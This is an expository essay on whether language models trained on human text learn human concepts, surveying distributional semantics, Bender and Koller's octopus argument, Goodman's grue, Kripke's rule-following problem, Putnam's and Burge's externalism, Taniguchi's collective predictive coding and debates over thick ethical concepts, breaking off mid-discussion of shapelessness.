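# Whether concepts learned from human text reflect the patterns humans find important

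## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network trained by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of human writing. The resulting systems can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these systems also come to categorise the world as people do.

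The disagreement is about whether a model learns concepts or only surface statistics. A concept is a way of grouping things that a person or a model can apply to new cases and use in inference. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognize an unfamiliar animal as a bird and infer that it probably hatched from an egg. Surface statistics are patterns in which words occur, and which occur together, regardless of what the words are about. A model that learned only these would represent the fact that "bird" often appears near "nest" and "sing", but nothing more about birds.

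### Words, contexts and numbers

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) points out that a model needs little more than a count of which word follows which to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". Other predictions improve with more knowledge. For example, a model that has to continue "The vet splinted the robin's broken" will do better if it has somehow learned that robins have wings.

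Linguists had reason to expect text to carry such information long before neural networks could generate text. The distributional hypothesis holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, illustrated it with three words. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same surroundings, except in sentences that discuss the two terms themselves. "Lawyer" shares some of those surroundings but rarely appears in others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris concluded that how much two words differ in meaning corresponds roughly to how much their surroundings differ.

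*Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that words with similar meanings will occur in similar contexts. The second is that words occurring in similar contexts will have similar meanings, and a language model depends on this one because it gets only contexts. Harris intended both, but he claimed only a rough correlation and did not think that language mirrors experience. He observed that people have ideas and feelings they cannot readily express in the language available to them, and that no one-to-one relation holds between a vocabulary and any independent classification of meanings. According to *What company do words keep?* (2022), Harris kept everything outside language out of his system, while J. R. Firth, the linguist usually cited alongside him, always grounded linguistic analysis in the social construction of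 facts.

To use the hypothesis, a computer has to turn contexts into numbers. A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input inside a model, and the representation of a word or a text is also called an embedding. The simplest kind is a list of counts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia in which "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near those three words 2, 0 and 1,670 times. If each list of counts is treated as an arrow in space, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words' contexts are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. The cosine is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital", calculated from counts of five context words chosen for illustration, without any information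 about what a fruit is.

Language models learn denser lists of numbers than these and revise them as they process text. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* describes such models as a generalisation of the older method, in which they begin with something like a lexicon of word embeddings and build further processing on top. The representation of "fire" therefore differs between a sentence about a campfire and one about a burning building.

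### Boundary, order and priority

"Does the model have the human concept of a bird?" can mean at least three things.

One version of the question is whether the model draws the category's boundary where people do, counting penguins and ostriches as birds but not bats or butterflies.

The question can also be about structure within a category. People consider some members better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. For instance, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A model might or might not rank birds in the same order.

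Finally, the question can be about priority. People notice, remember and mention some facts about birds, such as flight and song, and pass over others, such as the four-chambered heart. A thing's salience is how much it stands out or matters to people. A model could learn all of these facts without giving them the weight people do.

Success on one of these questions does not guarantee success on the others. A taxonomic database has a perfect boundary between birds and other animals, but it has no measure of typicality because it lists every species as an equal entry. A model that ranked birds by how often people write about them might wrongly rank the chicken as the most typical. And a model whose boundary and ordering both matched people's could still begin a summary of a page about a rare parrot with its wingspan, when most readers would first want to know that the species is dying out.

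### Why the choice is not a strict one

A model could acquire a human concept by learning from the surface statistics of text, so evidence of statistical learning does not by itself show that the model lacks human concepts. The dispute is over what the model ends up with after learning from those statistics.

Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that learning to predict text encourages a model to learn grammar. To predict well, a learner needs a compressed summary of what it has seen, and compression works only where there is structure to exploit. They borrow an example from Stephen Wolfram, the decimal 5.8144144144…, in which 144 repeats for ever. Anyone who spots the pattern can state the millionth digit without doing the division. Likewise, if grammatical structure organises sentences, finding it helps a model predict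 them. They also describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where every verb stood right next to its subject. That text was equally consistent with two rules, agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb, the models made the verb agree with the subject, as people do.

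This carries over to concepts only in part, for two reasons. First, grammar concerns how words are arranged, which text shows in full, whereas the concept of a bird concerns animals, which text only describes. Second, a network with an incentive to find structure may still not find it. The 2018 model BERT scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao rebalanced the questions so that single words no longer gave away the answer. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a network trained on prediction has learned a given concept or only a shortcut.

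Futrell and Mahowald offer a general reason for optimism, the "Contravariance Principle" of Cao and Yamins. A problem with more constraints has fewer solutions, so two very different systems that both solve a hard problem probably solved it in similar ways. The principle is plausible for vision, where artificial networks and primate brains develop similar detectors. It is less secure for concepts, because a model predicting text and a person living among birds do not obviously face the same problem.

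### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, which they represent as a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. A model trained only on form is given the expressions without the intents, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation between them.

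In a thought experiment that illustrates the point, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, taps the cable and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies as B used to reply to similarly worded messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it can't give useful advice.

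Bender and Koller argue that their point holds however much form the learner observes. They also imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. A tester then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They grant that the test is unfair, but they think it is unfair because the training data don't connect the words to what they refer to.

This argument establishes less about concepts than it first appears to. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus may notice that certain words are roughly interchangeable, and that whatever it learns reflects the speakers' intents, but they argue that it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The argument therefore applies most strongly to tests of a category's boundary that use actual objects. It leaves open whether a text-trained model would draw the right boundary among descriptions of objects, or order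 the members of a category as people do. Their conclusion that models learn "some reflection of meaning" also raises the question of how faithful that reflection is.

The argument's prediction has also held up less well than its definitions. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive conversational test, and when they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2025, Lupyan and colleagues wrote that nobody can reliably tell the best models' prose from people's. That does not refute the definition of meaning as a link to something outside language. Today's systems are also not clear examples of the octopus, because they may learn from more than text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "LLM" for networks that may process images, code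 and tool commands as well as prose, and Bender and Koller accepted that other kinds of data could supply some of what pure text lacks.

### Language as a compressed model of the world

Lupyan and colleagues instead treat a vocabulary as a store of discoveries. Very few people could invent number words, for example, yet almost anyone can learn them, and people who grow up without them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a numerate society. Every language holds thousands of such abstractions, which many generations have refined. They therefore argue that a sufficiently powerful learner that has to predict text across recipes, quarrels and scientific reports will recover both patterns among words and a model of what produced those words, which they call "the world through human eyes".

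If Lupyan and colleagues are right, a model trained on text should have human categories in particular, because the text comes from people who already use them. Most of their evidence is about humans. For example, people learn a category more easily when it has a name, and adults who lose language after a stroke find it harder to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. These findings make it credible that language carries concepts from one person to another, but they don't show that a network trained to predict text learns those concepts intact. Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be a systematic comparison of networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. Their view also gives more reason to expect a model to learn the boundaries between categories, which words mark, than to learn which categories people find important.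 How often people write about something is an imperfect guide to how much it matters to them.

Part of the conflict comes from different ideas of meaning. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, points to conceptual role semantics, a respectable tradition in which a symbol gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other symbols and its part in inference. On that account, the octopus's lack of coconuts is not decisive, and what matters is the structure of what it learned. Pavlick argues that if the relations among concepts in a text-only model match those in a system with access to the world, a few known correspondences should be enough to align the two, much as a walker who knows which way north and east are can work out south and west. In an experiment on colour words, Pavlick's group gave models examples of the primary and secondary colours plus 54 shades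 of pink and red, each with its grounded value. The largest models could then name distant colours such as navy well above chance, though far from perfectly. A learner with no structure beyond word frequencies should not manage this. Whether text can in principle fully determine such structure is partly a mathematical question.

### Measuring agreement

Claims that a model agrees with people rest on a few standard measures, which are easiest to see on invented data. Three people and two models rank four birds from most typical (1) to least typical (4):

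| Bird | Ann | Ben | Cara | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| sparrow | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| owl | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| penguin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's two ranks. Identical orders score 1, exactly reversed orders score −1, and unrelated orders score around 0. Model X differs from Ann by one place on the robin and one on the sparrow, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The correlation measures how much two orders disagree but not which items they disagree on, so Model Y also scores 0.8 against Ann, although its error, putting the penguin above the owl, is arguably odder.

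Representational similarity analysis applies the same idea to pairs, testing whether things that are close together for people are also close together in the model. This allows a questionnaire to be compared with a network's internal numbers, even though the two share no units. The human side often comes from ratings. In SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that Jurafsky and Martin describe, people scored "vanish" and "disappear" 9.8 out of 10 for similarity, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. Suppose that people rate robin–sparrow 9, sparrow–penguin 3 and robin–penguin 2, and that a model's cosines for those pairs are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.40. Both rank robin–sparrow first, but they order the other two pairs differently, so the rank correlation is 0.5. One swap lowers the correlation this much only because there are three pairs; a hundred birds would give 4,950. A test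 that includes only birds cannot show whether the model would classify a bat as a bird, no matter how many birds it includes.

The noise ceiling is the best average score a model could reach, given that people disagree with one another. In the table, Ann's ordering happens to be the best possible compromise among the three people. It scores 1 against Ann and 0.8 against each of the others, so the ceiling is the average, 0.87. Model X averages 0.73 against the three people and Model Y averages 0.60, though the two looked equally good when Ann was the only judge. If the people disagreed more, the ceiling might fall to 0.65, and a score of 0.60 would then be nearly as good as any model could get.

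## How a community fixes what its words mean

Comparing a model with a panel of people assumes that the people mean the same thing by "bird", even when they rank birds differently. Philosophers have long asked what makes this true, since each speaker has seen a limited number of birds and heard the word a limited number of times. Several influential answers appeal to the speaker's community, including its habits of using the word, its correction of mistakes and its experts. A model trained on text gets written traces of all three, and how much it can learn from them depends on which answer is right.

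### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before 2030, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses differ on whether an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green or blue.

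Everybody expects that emerald to be green. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman wanted to know why people treat one statement as a legitimate conjecture and not the other, when the same data support both. He called predicates fit for such conjectures "projectible". He was not asking for a guarantee that the emerald will be green, which was David Hume's older problem about induction.

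*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out Goodman's argument that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date because we define it using "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then, would have to explain "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would think our word had a date hidden in it.

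Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have projected "green" many times, meaning that they have used it to draw conclusions about cases they had not examined, and they have hardly ever projected "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman favored the one whose predicates have the better record of projection. He distinguished entrenchment from familiarity. People can use a word constantly without predicting anything with it, and a new word can be well entrenched if it picks out the same things as a word that already is.

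Text preserves a good deal of this record. Gardening manuals and gem guides are full of predictions that rely on "green", while "grue" appears mostly in philosophy, where nobody uses it to make real predictions about emeralds. A model that has to predict whole passages encounters the inferences people draw using a word, whereas a word count would capture only the word's familiarity. Models also learn from the science people have written, which connects "green" with chlorophyll and wavelengths of light. Some philosophers of science think that "green" and "grue" are on a par only in a contrived world containing little besides emeralds, and that treating them as equals in the real world would require rewriting all of science in grue-like terms.

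However, the learner must also extrapolate from the record itself. Suppose that every writer up to the end of the training data projects "green". Their usage fits both the rule "project green" and the rule "project green until 2030 and grue from then on". More text from before 2030 can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can entrenchment, because the learner would still have to decide how the record of entrenchment continues. So a learner needs some bias of its own, however much text it has. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts the suggestion that people got theirs from evolution, and that green things strike us as alike because recognising them helped our ancestors.

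In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald describe neural networks as having soft biases, meaning that a large network could represent a huge range of patterns but learns some much more readily than others. They cite an experiment in which Kallini and colleagues trained models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it, and found that every distorted version was harder to learn than English.

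This is good evidence that networks have biases suited to the grammar of human languages, but it is weaker evidence about categories. Image classifiers can rely on patterns of pixels that predict the right label but that no person would notice, which is why *Adversarial Examples* brings up Goodman. A text model has an advantage because people have already sorted the world into the words it learns from. It is therefore likely to use "green" as people do, but it could still generalize in grue-like ways where the text provides no convenient word.

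### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Goodman assumed that people know what they mean by "green", but Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means one thing by a word rather than another.

Verheggen restates Kripke's example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. In it, a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. A function called "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

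| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 31 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose someone answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic asks how she can be sure that she used to mean plus by "+". If she had meant quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, the answer that fits her past meaning would be 5.

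Her past answers don't settle which function she meant, because they fit both. Even if she once told herself to count out two heaps and then count them together, she has used the word "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can invent a deviant version of counting too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* summarises the everyday view that people meant something specific by their words in the past, and that this meaning determines how to use the words correctly now. The sceptic asks which fact about the woman determines what she meant, and Kripke argues that no candidate does.

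The most natural candidate is her disposition to answer 125, which she had even before anyone posed the problem. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before reaching the end of them. Her dispositions also include mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, her disposition fits some function other than addition, and if that function is what she means, none of her answers are errors. One could try to exclude the errors by asking what she would say under ideal conditions, but deciding which conditions are ideal requires already knowing that she means plus. Finally, a fact about what she will say doesn't establish what she should say, which meaning is supposed to do.

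Language models make this objection easy to see, because anyone who has a model's weights can determine its dispositions exactly. Suppose a model continues "68 + 57 =" with 115. It may be adding and failing to carry the one, or it may be correctly computing a different function that does not carry in this case. The model's probabilities are the same under both descriptions. An engineer might find a circuit that carries correctly in most other sums, which would favour the first description, but this is because those sums are correct by our standard, and that standard is not in the weights.

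Kripke read Wittgenstein as replacing the search for a fact inside the speaker with the question of when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus. A teacher says that a child means plus when the child's answers agree with the teacher's own in enough cases, and takes this back if the child starts answering 5. On this reading, correctness depends on agreement within a practice, and it makes no sense to say that someone considered in complete isolation means anything. Wittgenstein may not have held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that every reading of his argument is controversial.

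The solution also has a well-known weakness. Wright (1984) argues that the community is no better off than the lone speaker when it comes to objective meaning, because it too has worked through only finitely many sums. People who agree on an answer can call one person's different answer a mistake, but they have no standard by which everyone could be wrong.

If Kripke's account is right, models are in a better position than one might expect, because people have no hidden rule behind their use of "+" that a model could lack. People only agree in how they use the sign and correct one another. A model can certainly reach that agreement, but it is less clear whether it takes part in the correcting.

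Next-token training provides feedback from a human practice, but nobody corrects the model, and the text was written for someone else. Post-training is closer to correction by a community, because people judge the model's own answers. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models gain the ability to refer mainly in post-training, because human raters hold the models' words to a standard of truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model tuned on feedback is still only learning which tokens should follow which, and doesn't know that it is answering a question. This is not a sufficient objection to Kripke's account, because one could also describe a child's lessons purely as changes to synapses, and the teacher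 would still be entitled to say that the child had learned to add.

Correction by ordinary users is a weaker case. A user who points out that 115 is wrong may change the rest of the conversation, but the model's weights usually stay the same, so the next user may get 115 again. A pupil who forgot every lesson overnight would be a strange participant in arithmetic, but perhaps still a participant. Taking part in arithmetic is easier than taking part in the use of some other words. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, follows John McDowell in arguing that nobody can master a thick concept such as "courageous" without an evaluative outlook.

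### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) starts from the observation that people use words without being able to say exactly what they apply to. Many English speakers know that elms and beeches are trees but know nothing that distinguishes them. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. The speaker's word "beech" therefore refers to beeches, even though nothing in the speaker's head separates them from elms. Putnam concluded that ordinary speakers can talk about beeches because they defer to experts who can identify them, and he called this the division of linguistic labour. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) presents his argument for an audience in AI.

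Putnam also argued that a word's history helps determine what it means. He imagined a Twin Earth exactly like ours, except that its rivers contain XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids because the word was first applied to a different liquid on each planet.

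Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A patient who has had arthritis for years, and has many true beliefs about it, tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have had the concept of arthritis all along. Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same body and history, in a community that also applies "arthritis" to aches in the thigh. There his belief would have been true, but it would have been about a different ailment. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, so Burge concluded that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on the community.

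These arguments matter for models because they imply that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a student who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a false sentence claiming that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

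If a model trained on the same sentence outputs it, is the model like Luke or like the ants? Bender and Koller argued that form alone cannot yield meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a model's input was never form alone, because its words have histories of use that fix what they refer to, whether or not the user knows those histories. The question they leave open is whether a model belongs to the speech community. They offer the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to write fluently through a screen. They expect most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy is a human being with thoughts and wishes, and the intuition may rest on that more than on his fluency.

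Borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. Kripke observed that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that speakers also need intentions about what a word means on a particular occasion. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention decides whether she means the animal or the sports equipment, even if everyone around her assumes the other. The intention need not be conscious, as long as one of her two bat concepts, and not the other, leads her to speak. In their view, models have nothing equivalent, partly because a model gives the letters b-a-t the same vector whichever bat the text is about.

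That last step is weak, because the word's vector is the same only where the word enters the network, and changes with the context in later layers. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's criterion, a network would have something like the required intention if it had separate internal states for the two meanings of "bat" and one of those states produced the output. Their paper gives reasons to doubt that networks meet this criterion, but researchers can look inside networks to check whether such states exist.

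Lederman and Mahowald try to explain how text can have meaning when whatever produced it has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although a photocopier intends nothing, because its marks are copied from marks an author made. They call this derivative meaning, and argue that new sentences can have it too. For example, a program that swaps one name for another might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, since its words and grammar both come from human originals. If a program instead strings together random words, the words are meaningful, but any sentence they happen to form is not.

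They also identify a case that the photocopier comparison does not cover. Models can make up a name for something newly invented and then use it consistently. No person had used that name for that thing, so the model can't have inherited the reference. They suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions of a limited kind. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that the case is evidence even for someone who gives interpretationism only some credence.

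Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are completely right, we would learn little about whether a model's categories match people's. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis but is wrong about which conditions it covers, and Putnam's speaker refers to elms but can't tell them from other trees. Similarly, a model's word "elm" might refer to elms even if the model misdescribed every elm it discussed. People also defer to experts only about a category's boundaries. They rely on botanists to say which trees are elms, but they don't ask a botanist which tree is the best example of a tree or which facts about trees are worth mentioning.

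A model also differs from Putnam's speaker in that its training text includes field guides that explain how to tell elms from beeches. It may therefore be able to distinguish the trees by description, a task most people leave to experts. Using that knowledge well requires separating reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model that accepted a mistaken user's claim as readily as a field guide's would not be deferring to experts in Putnam's sense.

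### Pooling what people have perceived

Putnam's experts have seen the trees themselves. In *Collective Predictive Coding Hypothesis* (2024), the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi offers a formal account of how much of what people have seen and felt gets into the language that everyone else reads. Predictive coding is a theory that the brain builds internal representations to predict sensory input, and revises them when the predictions fail. Taniguchi proposes that a society as a whole does something similar, with its language as the shared representation.

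The simplest version has two people looking at the same object. Person 1 has sensory observations x₁ and an internal representation z₁ that makes sense of them. Person 2 has x₂ and z₂. They share a word for the object, w. The model ties these together as follows:

P(w, z₁, z₂, x₁, x₂) = P(w) · P(z₁|w) P(x₁|z₁) · P(z₂|w) P(x₂|z₂)

Someone who could see into both heads would choose a word using everything that both people had perceived. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each word would be proportional to P(w) P(z₁|w) P(z₂|w). Nobody can see into both heads, but Taniguchi shows that two people could reach the same result by talking:

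1. The speaker picks a word according to how well each one fits the speaker's own representation, that is, with probability P(w|z₁).
2. The listener compares the proposed word, w*, with the word w that the listener was already using. If w* fits the listener's representation at least as well, the listener adopts it. If it fits less well, the listener adopts it with probability P(z₂|w*) / P(z₂|w).
3. They swap roles and repeat, and each gradually adjusts their own categories to suit the words they have accepted.

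This is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. In general, the algorithm's acceptance rule would involve both people's representations, z₁ and z₂, but the speaker has already taken z₁ into account in choosing the word, so every term with z₁ cancels and the listener needs only z₂.

Suppose two people see an animal by a pond, and "frog" and "toad" are equally common words. The speaker got a good look at its warty skin, so P(z₁|w) is 0.6 for "toad" and 0.2 for "frog", and the speaker says "toad" three times out of four. The listener saw it jump, so the listener's corresponding probabilities are 0.3 for "toad" and 0.5 for "frog". A listener who was thinking "frog" switches to "toad" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and one who was thinking "toad" always accepts "frog". Over many rounds,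 the listener uses "toad" about 64% of the time. This matches the pooled evidence, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for "toad" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "frog". Alone, the listener would have said "toad" only 37.5% of the time, so what the speaker saw changed the listener's choice of word even though the listener never saw it.

If this process extended to a whole population over many generations, written language would be a huge sample of words that reflect what everyone has perceived. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore describe a large language model as a collective world model. The idea resembles Lupyan and colleagues' view that a vocabulary is a store of discoveries, but it adds a mechanism by which those discoveries could get there.

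The mathematics is sound, but it applies to human language only if people accept words in roughly the way the rule requires, and Putnam's speakers do not. Someone who calls a tree a beech because a botanist did so accepts the word regardless of what they see, so the word reflects only the botanist's perceptions. The account also starts with two people already attending to the same object. It explains what they come to call the animal by the pond, but not why they talked about the animal and ignored the reeds. It therefore gives a reason to expect text to reflect how people divide things into categories, but no comparable reason to expect it to reflect which things they find important.

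A reader of the text has a further problem, because they see only the words w, not z or x, and different perceptions could have led to the same words. How much a learner can recover from the words alone is a mathematical question, and work on natural latents is one approach to it.

### The alien readers

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who evolved separately for billions of years in another galaxy and learn only from human text. Within a year of arriving, they absorb nearly everything people have ever written and become superb conversationalists. They also let scientists experiment on their "brain-boxes". Resnik asks why anyone would expect those boxes to work like a human mind.

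Resnik disputes Futrell and Mahowald's claim that language models can serve as model systems for human language, and in particular their argument that systems solving the same hard problem tend to solve it in similar ways. He points out that sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey in the sea, but sharks evolved a sense for electric fields and dolphins a kind of sonar. Similarly, a program can compute the Fibonacci numbers step by step or by calling itself, with the same results. He adds that solutions have more room to differ in language than in object recognition, because language is a collection of very different problems rather than a single one. He uses the phrase "argument from amazingness" for the inference that a model must work as people do because its conversation is impressive.

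In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald agree that the thought experiment describes the present situation well, but disagree about what follows from it. They think the mind handles the parts of language in a more unified way than Resnik allows, so they expect more convergence. They also point out that dolphin scientists who were given a group of easily examined sharks would learn a great deal about catching prey, even from the differences. They concede that convergence might not happen in a given case, and that only research on the models can show whether it has.

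Both sides are arguing mainly about mechanism, but agreement about concepts doesn't require a shared mechanism. The two Fibonacci programs work differently but always produce the same numbers. Abbot and Costello could classify the same animals as birds that people do, and rate the robin a more typical bird than the penguin, through a process that no human brain uses.

Goodman's riddle gives a better reason to worry about the aliens. They evolved separately from us for billions of years, so the similarities that seem natural to them might not seem natural to us. They could have read every human prediction about emeralds and still make different predictions in cases the text didn't cover. A language model is a less extreme case because it starts from random weights and has no earlier interests that could compete with those of the people who wrote its training text. But it has no human upbringing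 either, and where the text doesn't settle how to generalize, it can rely only on the biases of its architecture and training.

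## Whether an outsider can learn concepts that carry a community's values

Resnik's aliens could learn which animals to call birds without caring what happens to them. Words such as "cruel" and "courageous" look harder to learn, because people use them to judge as well as to describe. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can apply such a word to new cases without understanding the values behind it. If they are right, a model trained on text must either misuse these words or have learned something about human values.

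### What cruel acts have in common

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A thick concept both evaluates and describes something, whereas a thin concept, such as good or wrong, evaluates it but describes very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfishness as an example of a thick concept. To call an act selfish is normally to criticise it, but not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person must also put themselves ahead of others to some degree.

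One natural theory splits a thick concept into two parts, so that "cruel" combines a neutral description of certain acts with disapproval of them. This suits non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements mainly express attitudes and not beliefs. John McDowell argued against such theories in "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). The encyclopedia reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

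1. If an evaluative concept splits into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, then someone could learn which cases the concept covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore, the concept does not split in this way.

To support the second step, McDowell imagined an outsider to a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. The outsider sees which acts the community praises but does not understand the point of praising them, so the outsider cannot tell which new acts would qualify.

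Examples make this plausible. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* cites Margaret Little's observation that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone sensitive or forget to invite someone to a party, while a spinal tap is painful without being cruel. Neither physical pain nor intent to harm picks out the cruel acts, since the uninvited person feels no physical pain and the host simply forgot. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing chocolate to a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and there is no obvious end to the facts that might matter.

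### The shapelessness thesis

Philosophers call the idea behind these examples shapelessness. Väyrynen distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" does not include a neutral description that unites all cruel acts. The strong version is about the word's extension, every actual or possible case to which it correctly applies. On this version, the extensions of evaluative terms "aren't unified under independently intelligible non-evaluative relations of real similarity", whether or not anyone thought those similarities were part of the terms' meanings. A similarity is independently intelligible if a person could grasp it without having the concept of cruelty.

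Putnam's example of water shows how the versions differ. People understood the word long before anyone discovered the chemical composition that all samples share. If only the weak version is true of "cruel", a learner with enough examples might likewise discover a neutral feature that cruel acts share, whereas the strong version implies that no such feature exists.

The strong version is compatible with the common view that two acts alike in every neutral respect must also be alike in cruelty. McDowell argued that this view leaves open whether cruel acts form a group that anyone could pick out in neutral terms. Väyrynen, however, found no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. The firmest conclusion he found anyone defending was Kirchin's, that it is true for all we know.

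The argument about outsiders also rules out fewer theories than its supporters have thought. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, grants that it works against R. M. Hare, who held that a neutral term could cover exactly the acts people call tactful. The argument does not work against a theory on which "tactful" specifies only a general kind of quality, such as one related to concern for others' feelings, and evaluation determines which qualities of that kind make an act good. On this theory, a neutral pattern may exist, but an outsider would be very unlikely to find it without making the evaluations. This is a serious obstacle for a person, but a smaller one for a system trained on millions of descriptions of human behaviour.

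Roberts also points out that McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, not just thick concepts. If he was right, the same difficulty arises for "wrong".

### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. According to Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), the three philosophers think the best explanation for this is that the examples have something in common and that learners have grasped it.

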